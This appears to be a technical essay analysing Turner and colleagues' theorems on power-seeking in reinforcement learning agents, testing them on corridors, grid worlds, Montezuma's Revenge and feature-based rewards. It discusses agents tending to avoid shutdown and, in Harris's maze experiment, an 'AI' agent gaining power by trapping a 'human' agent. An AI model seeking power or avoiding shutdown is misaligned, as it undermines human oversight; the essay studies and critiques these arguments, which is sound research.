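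Thorstad sees a dilemma. If agents would tend to enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If agents would value all of Dreamland's states about equally, then counting states was never a good guide to what they would do, and this applies to the original shutdown state too. A defender could answer that the states outside Dreamland differ in ways that reward functions are likely to reflect, while those inside do not. But that is a claim about which reward functions are likely, and the theorems use permutation counts so that no such claim is needed.

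### Discount factors close to 1

Treating the results about average reward as approximately true when γ is 0.99 or 0.999 is partly justified for POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so if one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also does so for every γ close enough to 1. They left the corresponding question about optimal policies to future work.

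For a single reward function, the optimal policies stop changing once γ is high enough, but they may not include every average-optimal policy. When two policies have the same average reward, an agent with γ just below 1 still prefers the one with better rewards along the way. With a penalty in the corridor, both directions are average-optimal, since the agent passes through the corridor only once, but at γ = 0.9999 only going left is optimal. The ten-to-one count for Left therefore persists as γ approaches 1. At γ = 1, ten of the eleven decided cases become ties and the remaining one favours Right.

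Excluding ties doesn't give us a single discount factor that works for all orbits. Suppose we take the reward function with one penalty and give the other 19 states slightly different rewards very close to zero. For any fixed γ below 1, we can make these differences so small that going left is still optimal whenever the penalty is in the corridor, which happens in half of all permutations. Left is also optimal in some permutations where the penalty is on an ending on the right, for instance when the left ending has the highest reward. So Left has a majority in this orbit. Raising γ would eventually reverse the result, but another orbit, with even smaller differences, would then favour Left.

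### What carries over to learned policies

All these theorems are about optimal policies. They also apply to learned policies for a given orbit if the orbit has no ties and training is long and varied enough to find an optimal policy under every reward function in it. These conditions are harder to meet in some environments than in others.

The corridor is easy to explore, because an agent that enters it can't take a wrong turn until the last state. For example, suppose an epsilon-greedy Q-learner starts with all values at zero and uses a step size of 1, a γ of 0.9 and random tie-breaking. Each run ends when the learner reaches an ending, and one of the nine endings on the right has a reward of 1. The learner goes right in half of its runs and needs nine trips there on average to find the reward. It needs ten more for the reward to affect the values at the start. The total is 19 trips, or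 about 38 runs, compared with about four million runs for the tree with a million endings. After 1,000 runs, the learned policy is almost certain to be optimal for all 20 placements of the reward, so the count for learned policies is also 19 to one.

Small changes make learning much harder. If every corridor state had a door back to the start, a learner choosing at random would get through the corridor only about once in 570 trips. If every state had a positive reward, a learner that tried the left ending first would tend to get stuck there, like the robot in the five-room house. With ε at 0.1, it would then take about 220 runs on average before the rewards behind the doors could affect the learner's first step.

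Noise matters most when γ is low. At γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 behind a door adds only about 0.001 to the value of going right. The learner can detect this difference when rewards are exact, but if every reward had noise with a variance of 1, it would need on the order of a million samples to distinguish the difference from zero.

The discount factor limits how strong the tendency can be, even with perfect training. A learner trained at γ = 0.9 converges to the policies that are optimal at 0.9. With ten corridor states, nine doors and uniform rewards, it learns to go right for 64% of reward draws, although going right is average-optimal for 90% of them.

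## Grid worlds and the effect of layout

An agent that enters the corridor can't turn round, so its first step determines which outcomes it can still reach, while an agent on an open floor can undo most of its moves. Whether an environment favours the larger set of outcomes depends heavily on whether the agent can reverse its moves.

### Moves that the agent can undo

Suppose an agent can step from state s to state s′ and back again, each time with certainty, and all rewards lie between b and c. In Proposition 5.5, Turner and colleagues prove that the POWER of the two states, meaning the average best value attainable from each, differs by at most

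(c − b)(1 − γ)

The reason is that an agent in s can always step to s′ and continue from there, which gives

POWER(s) ≥ (1 − γ) × (average reward at s′) + γ × POWER(s′)

The detour takes the agent one extra step, which has a weight of 1 − γ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. For uniform rewards, the true limit is half the bound, because the average reward at s′ is 1/2 and POWER is at most 1. For a very short-sighted agent (γ near 0), the bound is close to the whole range of rewards, so it rules out almost nothing.

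If the agent can undo every move, its first step also doesn't affect the average reward it can achieve in the long run. Every action is therefore average-optimal under every reward function, so the actions tie under all permutations. The agent can still tend to end up in some states more than others.

Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can move freely through three similar rooms. Its position consists of a room number and a place within the room, so exchanging two room numbers turns whatever the robot can do in one room into something it can do in another. Suppose each room has nine cells where the robot can stop. Rooms 2 and 3 then contain two copies of room 1, and by Turner and Tadepalli's n-to-one theorem, average-optimal policies tend to end up in room 2 or 3 rather than room 1, by two to one. This tendency affects the robot's first step only if a door locks behind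 the robot. If the robot starts outside the rooms, and one locking door leads to room 1 while another leads to rooms 2 and 3, it tends to choose the second door, again by two to one.

The guarantee is more sensitive than the behaviour to small changes in the layout. A pillar that takes up one cell of room 2 leaves 17 cells in rooms 2 and 3 against 9, and the guarantee drops to one-to-one. But if all rewards differ, the best cell is in room 2 or 3 in 17/26 (65%) of the permutations, compared with 67% without the pillar.

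Terminal states, such as shutdown, have the same effect as a locking door. If someone restarts the robot every morning, "off" is no longer terminal. A night without power then doesn't lower the robot's long-run average reward, so an average-optimal robot has no long-run reason to avoid the off switch.

A policy that keeps options open at first may still close them later. Turner and colleagues consider a robot in a room with a vase, and suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, since that would reduce the available options. Their result about optimal actions doesn't strictly cover an open floor, because it requires that no third action lead into either branch. But suppose the robot can stand in nine places with the vase whole and in the same nine with it broken. If all 18 states have different rewards, the best state has a broken vase in half of the permutations,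 and in those cases a far-sighted robot will eventually break it.

### Irregular randomness

Randomness that works the same way everywhere doesn't prevent one set from containing a copy of another. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness can prevent this, and they left sets that are only "almost similar" to future work.

For example, a robot must settle permanently in one of three resting spots, one in A and two in B. Each spot has a ledge beside it. At each step on the spot, the robot slips onto the ledge with probability p, and it climbs back on the next step. In the long run, it spends a share 1/(1 + p) of its time on the spot. If p is 0.1 everywhere, every spot gives the same split between spot and ledge, 10/11 to 1/11, and B contains two copies of A. If p is 0.2 in B but still 0.1 in A, the split in B is 5/6 to 1/6. Relabelling the states moves these shares between states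 without changing their values, so B no longer contains a copy of A.

The count can then fall short of two-to-one. If three of the six states have a reward of 1 and the other three have 0, there are 20 arrangements.

| Chance of slipping | Favour B | Favour A | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Slightly lower in A | 12 | 8 | 0 |

In three of the four ties, A's spot and at least one of B's spots have a reward of 1, but no spot also has a reward on its ledge. A wins all three if it has even a slight advantage in footing.

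### POWER in a maze

Many layouts are too irregular for a proof, but a computer can estimate their POWER. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, did this in 2022 for an agent on a grid that can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. The program repeatedly draws a reward for each cell, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. It finds an optimal policy for each resulting reward function by value iteration and averages the resulting values. Gladstone AI later released the code as POWERplay.

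Harris used a 3 × 3 grid, a 7 × 7 maze with 31 open cells, and a 220-cell grid shaped like a robot's face. When γ is near 0, the agent takes the best reward within one step, so a cell with k cells in reach, counting itself, has by definition a POWER of k/(k + 1). When γ is near 1, the agent can get the best reward on the grid from any starting cell.

| Cell | Cells in reach | POWER as γ → 0 | POWER as γ → 1 |
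|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 grid, corner | 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 3 × 3 grid, side | 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 × 3 grid, centre | 5 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Maze, dead end | 2 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Maze, corridor | 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Maze, three-way junction | 4 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

In the maze at γ = 0.01, Harris found the highest POWER at the junctions, which differed little from one another, and the lowest at the dead ends. As γ rose towards 0.99, the highest values moved to a few cells near the centre, because a far-sighted agent loses a little reward with every step it has to walk. For example, a junction near the edge and one at the centre each have three exits, but the first is at least 10 steps from the opposite corner, while the second is at most 7 steps from any cell. A short-sighted agent gains nothing from the shorter distances. The larger grid showed the same pattern.

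As γ rises, the differences in POWER between states shrink, so Harris's description of POWER concentrating in fewer states is right only about the ranking. With γ near 0, junctions have 0.13 more POWER than dead ends. At γ = 0.99, the argument behind Proposition 5.5 bounds the gap between cells ten steps apart below 0.05, and the gap goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The animated heat map doesn't show this because it rescales its colours for every value of γ.

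A longer planning horizon increases POWER on these grids, where the agent can stay in any cell. Harris states that this is always true, but in the eight-state environment the POWER of the left room's entrance falls as γ rises.

The ranking of cells also depends on the reward distribution. If only one dead end ever had a reward, no cell would have more POWER than that dead end. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues more generally that options can't always be ranked by power without substantive information about the agent's goals.

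### A second agent in the maze

In a follow-up, *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) put two agents in the 31-cell maze (simonsdsuo is Simon Suo's username). They first trained a "human" agent on many reward functions, then froze its policies and trained an "AI" agent against them. Each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions, so there are 31 × 31 = 961 states. The two agents' reward functions are independent.

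At γ = 0.1, the human agent's POWER in one cell was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI stood at a junction with more moves available. Across all states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was −0.54, although their rewards were uncorrelated.

Harris and simonsdsuo then forbade the agents to share a cell. The human agent's POWER in the same two positions became 0.640 and 0.651, reversing their order, because the AI in the corridor was right next to it and blocked its way. The correlation weakened to −0.45, since both agents now did better at a distance. At γ = 0.99, the same rule instead strengthened the correlation, from −0.32 to −0.45. The AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human agent in a corridor by blocking the only way out. Signs of this option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9.

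### Passing through and ending up

These computations measure how useful a position is on average, not how often an agent will settle there. In a plus-shaped room of five cells, the centre has the most POWER at any γ strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a far-sighted robot starts in one of the arms and each cell is equally likely to have the highest reward. The robot stays where it is in one fifth of reward draws, moves to the centre and stays there in another fifth, and crosses the centre to reach a different arm in the remaining three fifths. It therefore visits the centre in 80% of draws but settles there in 20%, the same as for any other cell. The two figures differ only because the robot can leave the centre, as in Turner and colleagues' example of a robot that could stand still in the middle of a room.

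Harris predicted, in reply to a reader, that an agent's POWER would typically rise as it moved to a junction and then fall as it moved on to its goal. In the plus-shaped room with γ near 0, the successive cells along such a route have POWER values of 0.67, 0.83 and 0.67.

### More POWER, but less often optimal

An action can lead to more POWER and still be optimal for fewer reward functions. Turner and colleagues prove this with a small example in an appendix, and the following layout reproduces their figures. A robot starts at a crossroads. North leads to a terrace, where it can stay indefinitely or go on to a hall. North-east leads straight to the hall. From the hall, the robot must enter one of two rooms, where it stays permanently.

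When rewards are drawn uniformly and γ approaches 1, the terrace has a POWER of 3/4 because the robot can get the best of three rewards from there. The hall has a POWER of 2/3 because it offers the best of two. But going north is optimal only if the terrace has the highest of the three rewards, which happens in 1/3 of the draws. In the other 2/3, one of the rooms has the highest reward and the terrace only delays the robot, so going north-east is optimal.

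The two measures disagree because only POWER accounts for how much is at stake. When the terrace is best, going north gains the difference between the highest and second-highest of three rewards, which is 1/4 on average. When a room is best, going north delays the robot by one step. At γ = 0.99 the loss from this delay averages about 0.004 on the same scale, and it vanishes as γ approaches 1. In that limit, the average gain from going north is 1/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, which is the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. Turner and colleagues compare POWER to a mean and the count to a median.

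The count is different for an average-optimal agent, which ignores a single step of delay. North is optimal under every reward function, because every place remains reachable, while north-east is optimal under only 2/3 of them. A learner's choices may not match either count. If its value estimates are off by more than 0.004, it can't reliably tell the two routes apart when a room is best, and its choice may depend on its starting values or tie-breaking.

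The disagreement disappears if we close the path from the terrace to the hall. The terrace then leads to only one ending, and its POWER falls from 3/4 to 1/2, while the hall's stays at 2/3. Near γ = 1, north-east is still optimal in 2/3 of the draws, so it now scores higher on both measures. Turner and colleagues show that this agreement holds generally for average reward. If two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other, the action with the larger set tends both to be average-optimal and to lead to more POWER.

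## Sparse rewards and stronger algorithms in Montezuma's Revenge

A computer can find optimal policies for a 31-cell maze under thousands of reward functions, but not for a whole video game. Turner and Tadepalli therefore used Montezuma's Revenge to see how much they could establish without calculating any policies.

In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game from the 1980s, the player explores a temple, avoids deadly traps and earns points for picking up items, opening doors and completing a level. The player starts on a platform in a locked room. To escape, the player has to climb ladders, jump over an enemy and pick up a key, roughly in that order (Lewis, *Algorithm helps AI triumph in legendary Atari game*, 2019). A learner that moves at random rarely manages this, and until it does, every action earns zero. The tree with a million endings posed the same problem.

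### The first action and the final screen

The five-armed bandit represented the player's first move. A symmetric learner tends to choose a move other than "down" by four to one, even if every other move is fatal.

Rewards on later outcomes have the opposite effect. Suppose the four fatal moves all lead to the same "game over" screen, while "down" can lead to 99 other final screens. If the five actions have five different rewards, the best action is fatal under 80% of the permutations. If the 100 final screens have 100 different rewards instead, reaching the best screen requires going down under 99% of the permutations. The game and the learner are the same in both cases, and the only change is whether rewards are assigned to actions or to final screens.

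### Rewards on the final screen

For the rest of their analysis, Turner and Tadepalli look at whether the player leaves the first room. They let the game run for 1,000 steps and count only the reward of the last screen. Set B contains the final screens that the player can reach only by leaving the first room, and set A contains the other reachable ones. An exact maximiser picks the reachable screen with the highest reward, breaking ties at random, and makes whatever moves lead there.

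Proposition C.4 gives this maximiser an n-to-one tendency towards B, where n is the number of screens in B divided by the number in A, rounded down. The proof uses the Pac-Man argument with larger sets. If the game is deterministic, the player can reach each of these screens with certainty, so any two can swap places. With 1,000 screens in A and 50,500 in B, we can divide B into 50 separate blocks of 1,000, with 500 screens left over. Swapping A with each block gives 50 copies, so the tendency is 50-to-one.

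A player can leave the room and come back, so a final screen in A doesn't prove that the player stayed. But a player who never left must end on a screen in A, and a player who ends on a screen in B must have left. At least the same factor therefore applies to leaving the room at any time during the 1,000 steps.

The proof gives a formula for n but doesn't establish its value. Turner and Tadepalli argue that B is far larger because leaving gives access to more rooms, scores and inventories. This is plausible, but they don't count the screens. The value of n also depends on the time limit, since B would be empty if the game stopped before anyone could fetch the key and open a door.

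The proof also relies on the game being deterministic, but researchers now usually test on a version with "sticky actions", in which the game repeats the player's previous action 25% of the time. Each policy then leads to a lottery over final screens. Turner and Tadepalli expect the analysis to "proceed similarly", but a lottery in A needs copies in B with the same probabilities. A spot near the start and a spot behind several traps are unlikely to be reached with the same probabilities, so the proof doesn't carry over directly to this version.

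### Rewards on four kinds of item

A designer is unlikely to write a separate number for every possible screen. In a second version of the problem, the reward depends only on the items that the player holds at the end:

reward = w₁ × keys + w₂ × swords + w₃ × torches + w₄ × amulets

A permutation now reassigns the four weights, so an orbit has at most 24 members. A player who stays in the first room can finish with one key or nothing. A player who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch, only an amulet, or nothing, among other combinations.

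An exact maximiser has a three-to-one tendency to leave (Proposition C.9). If the weights are positive and the player does best by staying with the key, the key must have the highest weight. Swapping its weight with the sword's makes a sword worth more than a key, and the player has to leave to get one. The same is true of swaps with the torch or the amulet. Each swap puts the highest weight on a different item, so the three resulting reward functions are all different.

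Turner and Tadepalli state the proposition for all weights but prove it only for positive ones. We can prove the rest with one more assumption. Suppose that, outside the first room, the screens with only a sword, those with only a torch, those with only an amulet and those with nothing each outnumber all the screens in A. A maximiser that breaks ties at random among screens will then favour staying only if the key's weight is positive and higher than the other three, so the same three swaps also work for negative weights.

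With positive weights, the true tendency is stronger than three-to-one. Turner and Tadepalli note that a player who explores the three rooms to the right can finish with both a sword and a key. Because the sword's weight is positive, the two are worth more than a key alone, so every permutation favours leaving. Staying can be optimal only if other items lower the reward. For example, if the key has a weight of 1 and the others have −1, the player may do best to take the key and stay. The other three permutations of these weights favour leaving.

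Turner and Tadepalli exclude the all-zero reward function when they turn to learning algorithms. An exact maximiser of this function picks a final screen at random, because all of them have equal reward, and that screen is probably outside the first room. A learning algorithm gets no signal from a reward of zero, so Turner and Tadepalli expect it to stay where it started. Permuting the function's four zeros changes nothing, so no permutation can lead the algorithm elsewhere.

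### DQN and Go-Explore

The analysis of learning algorithms is informal. DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015, is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. Turner and Tadepalli cite *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) for DQN's score of zero in Montezuma's Revenge. They infer that DQN never picked up the first key, and so never saw the other items, which are all behind locked doors.

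No choice of item weights could therefore have redirected DQN, because every reward it received would still have been zero. Training would have gone the same way and left the player in the first room. All permutations favour A, as they did for the stubborn rule in Pac-Man. The argument is sound if DQN never got the key, but it relies on a published score, not on an experiment that trained DQN on item rewards.

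Later versions of the same algorithm do find some rewards. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, list scores for Rainbow, an improved DQN, of 0 after 250,000 training steps, 50 after 2.5 million and 544 after 25 million. So whether item rewards have begun to affect behaviour depends on the length of training as well as on the algorithm.

A learner that finds the items may still be unable to tell their weights apart. DQN clips every reward to between −1 and 1 during training. If a key is worth 2 and a sword is worth 5, both count as 1, so swapping the weights has no effect. Go-Explore, which Turner and Tadepalli contrast with DQN, rescales rewards instead.

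Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, designed Go-Explore to remember places it has reached and return to them before exploring further. It shrinks each image of the game so that similar screens count as the same, and keeps an archive with the best known route to each kind of screen. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a screen from the archive.
2. Restore the game to that point.
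3. Make random moves from there.
4. Add any new kinds of screen to the archive.

A second phase trains a policy on the best routes, with sticky actions, so it can cope with disturbances. The resulting policies scored 43,791 on average, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method.

Go-Explore stores new kinds of screen whether or not they bring a reward. Under most choices of item weights, its archive should therefore come to include routes to many items, and the weights would mainly affect which route Go-Explore trains on. This makes it plausible that changing the weights would redirect the agent to different items. Turner and Tadepalli did not train Go-Explore on permuted item weights to test this.

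Ecoffet and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. It received a reward only if the object ended up on the target shelf. If A is one shelf and B is the other three, B outnumbers A three to one. Go-Explore learned to use the target shelf in 99% of trials. Its success rate hardly changed when the reward moved, even to a shelf with a door, as Turner's criterion for training processes requires. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found no rewards in a billion frames, so the position of the reward could not affect what it learned.

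### Are better algorithms easier to redirect?

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that algorithms are often impressive because people can redirect them, and they expect better algorithms to be more retargetable. In their Montezuma's Revenge example, any reasonable learner will stay at the start of the game if doing so earns a reward of 1. If the designer moves that reward to the end of the game, only a learner that explores extremely well will change its behaviour.

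Exploration has improved a great deal since then. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) introduced GowU, which runs many players in parallel, each making mostly random moves. When a player dies, GowU restarts it from the position of the surviving player with the most points or, if several are tied, the one on the least familiar screen. The search fails without this measure of unfamiliarity. Like Go-Explore, GowU needs a simulator that can restore earlier positions, and it trains a policy on the best routes afterwards.

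The table shows average scores in Montezuma's Revenge. The RND and BYOL-Hindsight methods supplement the game's own rewards with a bonus for unfamiliar screens.

| Player | How it explores | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Random moves | 0 |
| Rainbow, 25 million steps | Mostly random moves | 544 |
| Average human | | 4,753 |
| RND | Bonus for unfamiliar screens | 8,152 |
| BYOL-Hindsight | Bonus for unfamiliar screens | about 14,517 |
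| Go-Explore | Returns to stored screens | 43,791 |
| GowU | Restarts from the leading player | 196,312 |

These results support part of the claim. DQN could not be redirected out of the first room because it never found anything there or beyond, but later methods have removed that obstacle. For example, OpenAI's RND agent found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and occasionally all of them, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that’s better at Montezuma’s Revenge than humans*.

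But all the scores are based on one reward function, the game's own points, and an algorithm can do very well on it while being hard to redirect. Suppose that picking up a key loses 1 point and picking up a sword earns 10. The best policy is to pick up the key, open the door and fetch the sword. GowU would probably never reach the sword, because at the end of each round it moves every player in a group to the leader's position, and a player without a key has more points than one who has just picked it up. Go-Explore should do better if its archive distinguishes screens with and without the key, because it keeps new kinds of screen even when their scores are low. With these rewards, the algorithm with the higher score in the table could be the harder one to redirect.

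Bonuses for unfamiliar screens complicate the claim in a different way, because they encourage the learner to leave the first room whatever the item weights are. A learner that leaves under every permutation is retargetable only in the trivial sense, since the item weights play no part in its leaving. A designer might also find it difficult to make the learner stay.

Better learning also doesn't always strengthen the tendency towards the larger set. Its effect depends on where a weak algorithm ends up when it fails. In the five-armed bandit, more training weakened the tendency. In Montezuma's Revenge, a learner that finds no reward stays in A, so better exploration moves the count towards B.

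### Agents that use language models

A language model can explore differently because it starts with some knowledge of games. Sasso and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, four recent images from Montezuma's Revenge at a time and asked which action it would take to beat the game. The model identified the key as the goal but could not time the moves needed to reach it, and it scored 0, the same as DQN but for a different reason.

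*TALES* (2025) found that even the best agents scored below 15% on text adventures written for people. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) measured exploration separately from the reward that models earned, by calculating how much reward was still out of reach given what a model had discovered. Llama 3.3 and o1-mini earned similar rewards but differed significantly in how well they explored. This is a further reason not to infer retargetability from a score, since what a learner has discovered limits what it can reach under a new reward function.

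*Look Before You Leap* (2026) reported that language models still explored poorly in simulated household, science and crafting tasks, and that training them to explore improved their results.

By September 2026, the strongest models explored far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on unfamiliar games with sparse rewards and no instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. With that reasoning preserved, but at a different reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals.

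Language-model agents have also completed long commercial games, with some help from software:

- GPT-6 Astra finished the puzzle game Portal in about 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The game stayed paused while the model planned its moves, and the model received its character's position along with screenshots.
- Four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon killed the final boss in Minecraft after 27 hours, as Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports. They wrote 2,783 short programs and died 605 times. A software library told them where blocks and creatures were and planned their routes.

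GPT-6 Astra's results are better evidence for the claim than another high score in Montezuma's Revenge would be, because the same general-purpose model reached very different goals in different games. However, in each game it pursued a goal that the designers had meant players to reach, and a permutation can put the reward anywhere, including places no designer would choose.

The difference matters for methods that rely on a human-like sense of what is worth exploring. *SENSEI* (2025) used a vision-language model to compare images by how interesting they were, and rewarded a learner for reaching the interesting ones. The learner solved tasks with sparse, human-designed rewards while it was still exploring. Moving the reward to a place the model rates as uninteresting would remove this advantage, and might make the reward harder to find than it would be for a method that treats all unfamiliar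 places alike.

Memorised solutions would cause a similar problem, since an agent that follows a remembered walkthrough can score highly without being able to reach anything else. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) checked for this in text adventures by asking its language model for routes between named locations without showing it the game. The model answered at most about 20% of the questions correctly for any game, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses of common directions. The agents' scores are therefore unlikely to come from memorised routes, but the check doesn't show how the agents would respond if the rewards moved.

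## Reward functions that designers actually write

A permutation can put a reward anywhere, but designers choose rewards for a purpose. Suppose a simulated robot earns a reward equal to its x-coordinate and learns to run to the right. If a designer swaps x for y, the same training should produce a robot that runs along the y-axis. Turner used this example in the November 2021 post to illustrate redirecting a training process. The swap permutes the rewards of the robot's possible positions, and a designer could easily want either version.

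Most other permutations look like noise. If the floor is a 10 × 10 grid and the reward is the column number, from 1 to 10, each number appears in ten cells, so there are 100!/(10!)¹⁰, or about 2.4 × 10⁹², ways to arrange the numbers. Four of them reward movement in a single direction (right, left, up or down). An alphabet of 256 characters allows fewer than 2 × 10⁶⁰ formulas of up to 25 characters, so fewer than one arrangement in 10³² has a formula that short. To specify a typical arrangement, a designer would have to list the reward for each cell.

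So a result about most permutations could be true only because of reward functions that nobody would write.

### Unequal weights can reverse a count

A delivery robot that has finished its round can end the day by switching itself off in its dock, patrolling the warehouse or waiting in the hall. Set A contains only switching off, and set B contains the two endings in which the robot stays on. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, staying on is best under four of the six permutations.

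Suppose that designers usually want the robot to switch off, and that they are w times as likely to write each of the two functions that favour the dock as each of the other four.

| w | Chance that the dock is best | Chance that staying on is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 67% | 33% |
| 100 | 98% | 2% |

The count stays at four to two in every row. In general, if n times as many functions favour B as favour A, the chance that a designer writes one that favours A is w/(w + n). The designer is therefore more likely to favour A than B once w exceeds n, however large n is.

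Unequal weights can also strengthen a tendency. A designer of Pac-Man would rarely give death the highest reward. If w, the relative weight of reward functions that do so, is 1/4, survival is best with probability 89% instead of 67%.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their "voting" analogy gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although designers may be more likely to specify some members than others. They argue that without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under the conditions of their theorems. They add that we do have other information, because designers usually try to write a good reward function. They respond that it may still be hard to find a member of the orbit that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, but the theorems don't prove this.

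Turner also listed limitations in his blog posts. The theorems don't cover an agent that is uncertain which environment it is in, and some environments lack the necessary symmetries. The theorems also did not account for how people express reward functions in practice, a problem Turner later tried to solve.

### What the theorems need from designers

Part of the objection fails because the theorems hold within every orbit. Only preferences between members of the same orbit can reverse the result.

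We can extend the counting proof to allow for such preferences. Let P(R) be the probability that a designer writes the reward function R. Suppose that n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ meet the conditions for n-retargetability, and that for every R that favours A, each permuted version is at least c times as likely as the original:

P(φᵢR) ≥ c × P(R)

The permuted versions all favour B and are all different, so adding up their probabilities gives

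P(the designer's function favours B) ≥ n × c × P(the designer's function favours A)

When the weights are equal, c = 1. In the delivery robot's third row, n is 2 and c is 1/4, so B is guaranteed only half the probability of A, and it gets exactly half. For the running robot, designers are probably about as likely to reward y as x, so c is close to 1 for that swap. For a swap that turned a simple rule into noise, c would be tiny.

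Turner and Tadepalli exclude implausible functions from the allowed set, but the set must still contain the permuted functions needed for retargetability. Adding a function that favours B never breaks this condition, but adding one that favours A can. In the three-outcome Pac-Man, for example, suppose the only allowed rewards for death, cherry and apple are (10, 5, 0), (5, 10, 0) and (0, 5, 10). The first favours death, and swapping death's reward with either fruit's produces one of the others, so the allowed functions still favour fruit over death by two to one. If we also allow (10, 0, 5), which favours death, but neither of its swapped versions, the count becomes two against two.

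Restricting which reward functions are allowed removes the noise, but the theorem still gives the remaining functions equal weight. It works best when those functions are about equally natural.

### Rewards built from features

Designers usually base rewards on a few observable features, such as a score or a position, and give each feature a weight. In a later blog post about such rewards, Turner pointed out that nobody could choose a separate number for each of a trillion states. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, we can permute the weights instead of the rewards of individual states, as Turner and Tadepalli did with four kinds of item in Montezuma's Revenge.

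In the post's first example, an agent that maximises average reward can go left and stop on a blank square or a triangle, or go right and stop on a blank square, a circle or a star. If every square has its own reward, the left has two places to stop and the right has three. Three isn't a multiple of two, so the theorems guarantee only a one-to-one tendency to go right. If only shapes earn rewards, the left has one rewarded stop and the right has two, so the guarantee rises to two-to-one.

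Other features weaken the guarantee. If the reward depends only on whether the agent is dead or alive, there are only two weights to swap, so the guarantee is one-to-one. Turner notes that the ratio could be 1,000-to-one or more if every state had its own reward.

The guarantee can disappear altogether when the reward depends on coordinates. Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0). It can go left to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), or right to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). It can stop at any of these points, and the reward is ax + by.

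| Weights (a, b) | Best result on the left | Best result on the right | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −1 | 1 | Right |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | Right |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | −1 | Left |
| (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | Left |

Swapping the two weights never changes which direction is better here. The first two rows form one orbit, in which right is always better, and the last two form another, in which left is always better. Changing the sign of a weight would redirect the robot, but a sign change isn't a permutation of the weights.

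Turner also reasoned, without running any training, about a program learning to play the strategy game StarCraft II, where the reward is a weighted sum of the resources a player has at the end. If all the weights are zero, the program learns nothing and soon loses. If all are negative, it learns to throw its resources away, after which losing doesn't affect its reward. If any weight is positive, it learns to gather that resource, which requires staying in the game. The result depends on the signs of the weights, so permuting them adds little to the analysis. Turner said he could have worked all of this out without the theorems.

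A reader questioned the case of negative weights, suggesting that a player who starts with a huge stock of resources might need to defeat the opponent first to get rid of the stock without interference. Turner agreed that this could happen in other games but said it doesn't in the real StarCraft II, where players start with little. A reward that looks harmless in one environment may therefore encourage the pursuit of power in another.

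### Rewards that depend on actions

Restricting rewards to those designers would plausibly write can also create a tendency that a larger set of reward functions lacks. Suppose a robot presses one of two buttons at each of 11 steps. Pressing the left button first destroys the robot, after which neither button has any effect and the screen stays black. Pressing the right button first keeps the robot running, and every later press changes what it sees.

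There are 1,024 sequences of presses that start with left and 1,024 that start with right. If the reward function can assign a separate number to every sequence, we can match each sequence that destroys the robot with one that doesn't, so the orbit has no majority for survival. But if the reward depends only on what appears on the screen, all the sequences that start with left count as one outcome, while those that start with right still count as 1,024, so the tendency to survive is 1,024-to-one.

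Turner used this kind of argument to explain why the tendency disappears when goals can depend on the full history of actions and observations, but is strong when they can depend only on observations. It is weaker when rewards depend only on states, because different histories can end in the same state. In the example, if a surviving robot could finish on 50 different screens and only the last screen counted, the tendency would be 50-to-one.

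The restriction seems reasonable here, since few designers would care which actions a robot selected after it was destroyed. It excludes reward functions that reward particular actions, such as pressing a stop button on command.

### Reward shaping

Designers often add small rewards to guide a learner towards a target, a practice called reward shaping. In the tree with a million endings, the learner needed about four million runs to find a single reward and learn the way to it. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.01 for each of the 21 correct steps, the learner gets feedback at every fork and reaches the reward in fewer than 40 runs on average.

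The bonuses help only with that target. Suppose we move the main reward to an ending in the other half of the tree and leave the bonuses where they were. Once the learner knows the old trail, it reaches the new ending only if a random move takes it into that half at the top of the tree and it then guesses 19 forks correctly. This happens in about one run in 11 million, compared with one in two million without any bonuses. If we permute the bonuses too, they are scattered among about two million states and no longer form a trail.

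A trail of shaping rewards leading to one target breaks Turner's criterion for training processes, because moving the target's reward without moving the trail makes the learner much less likely to reach it. The designer could lay a new trail for each target, but the reward functions would then differ by more than a swap of rewards between two endings. Turner observed that the criterion holds for a larger set of reward functions when the learner needs less shaping.

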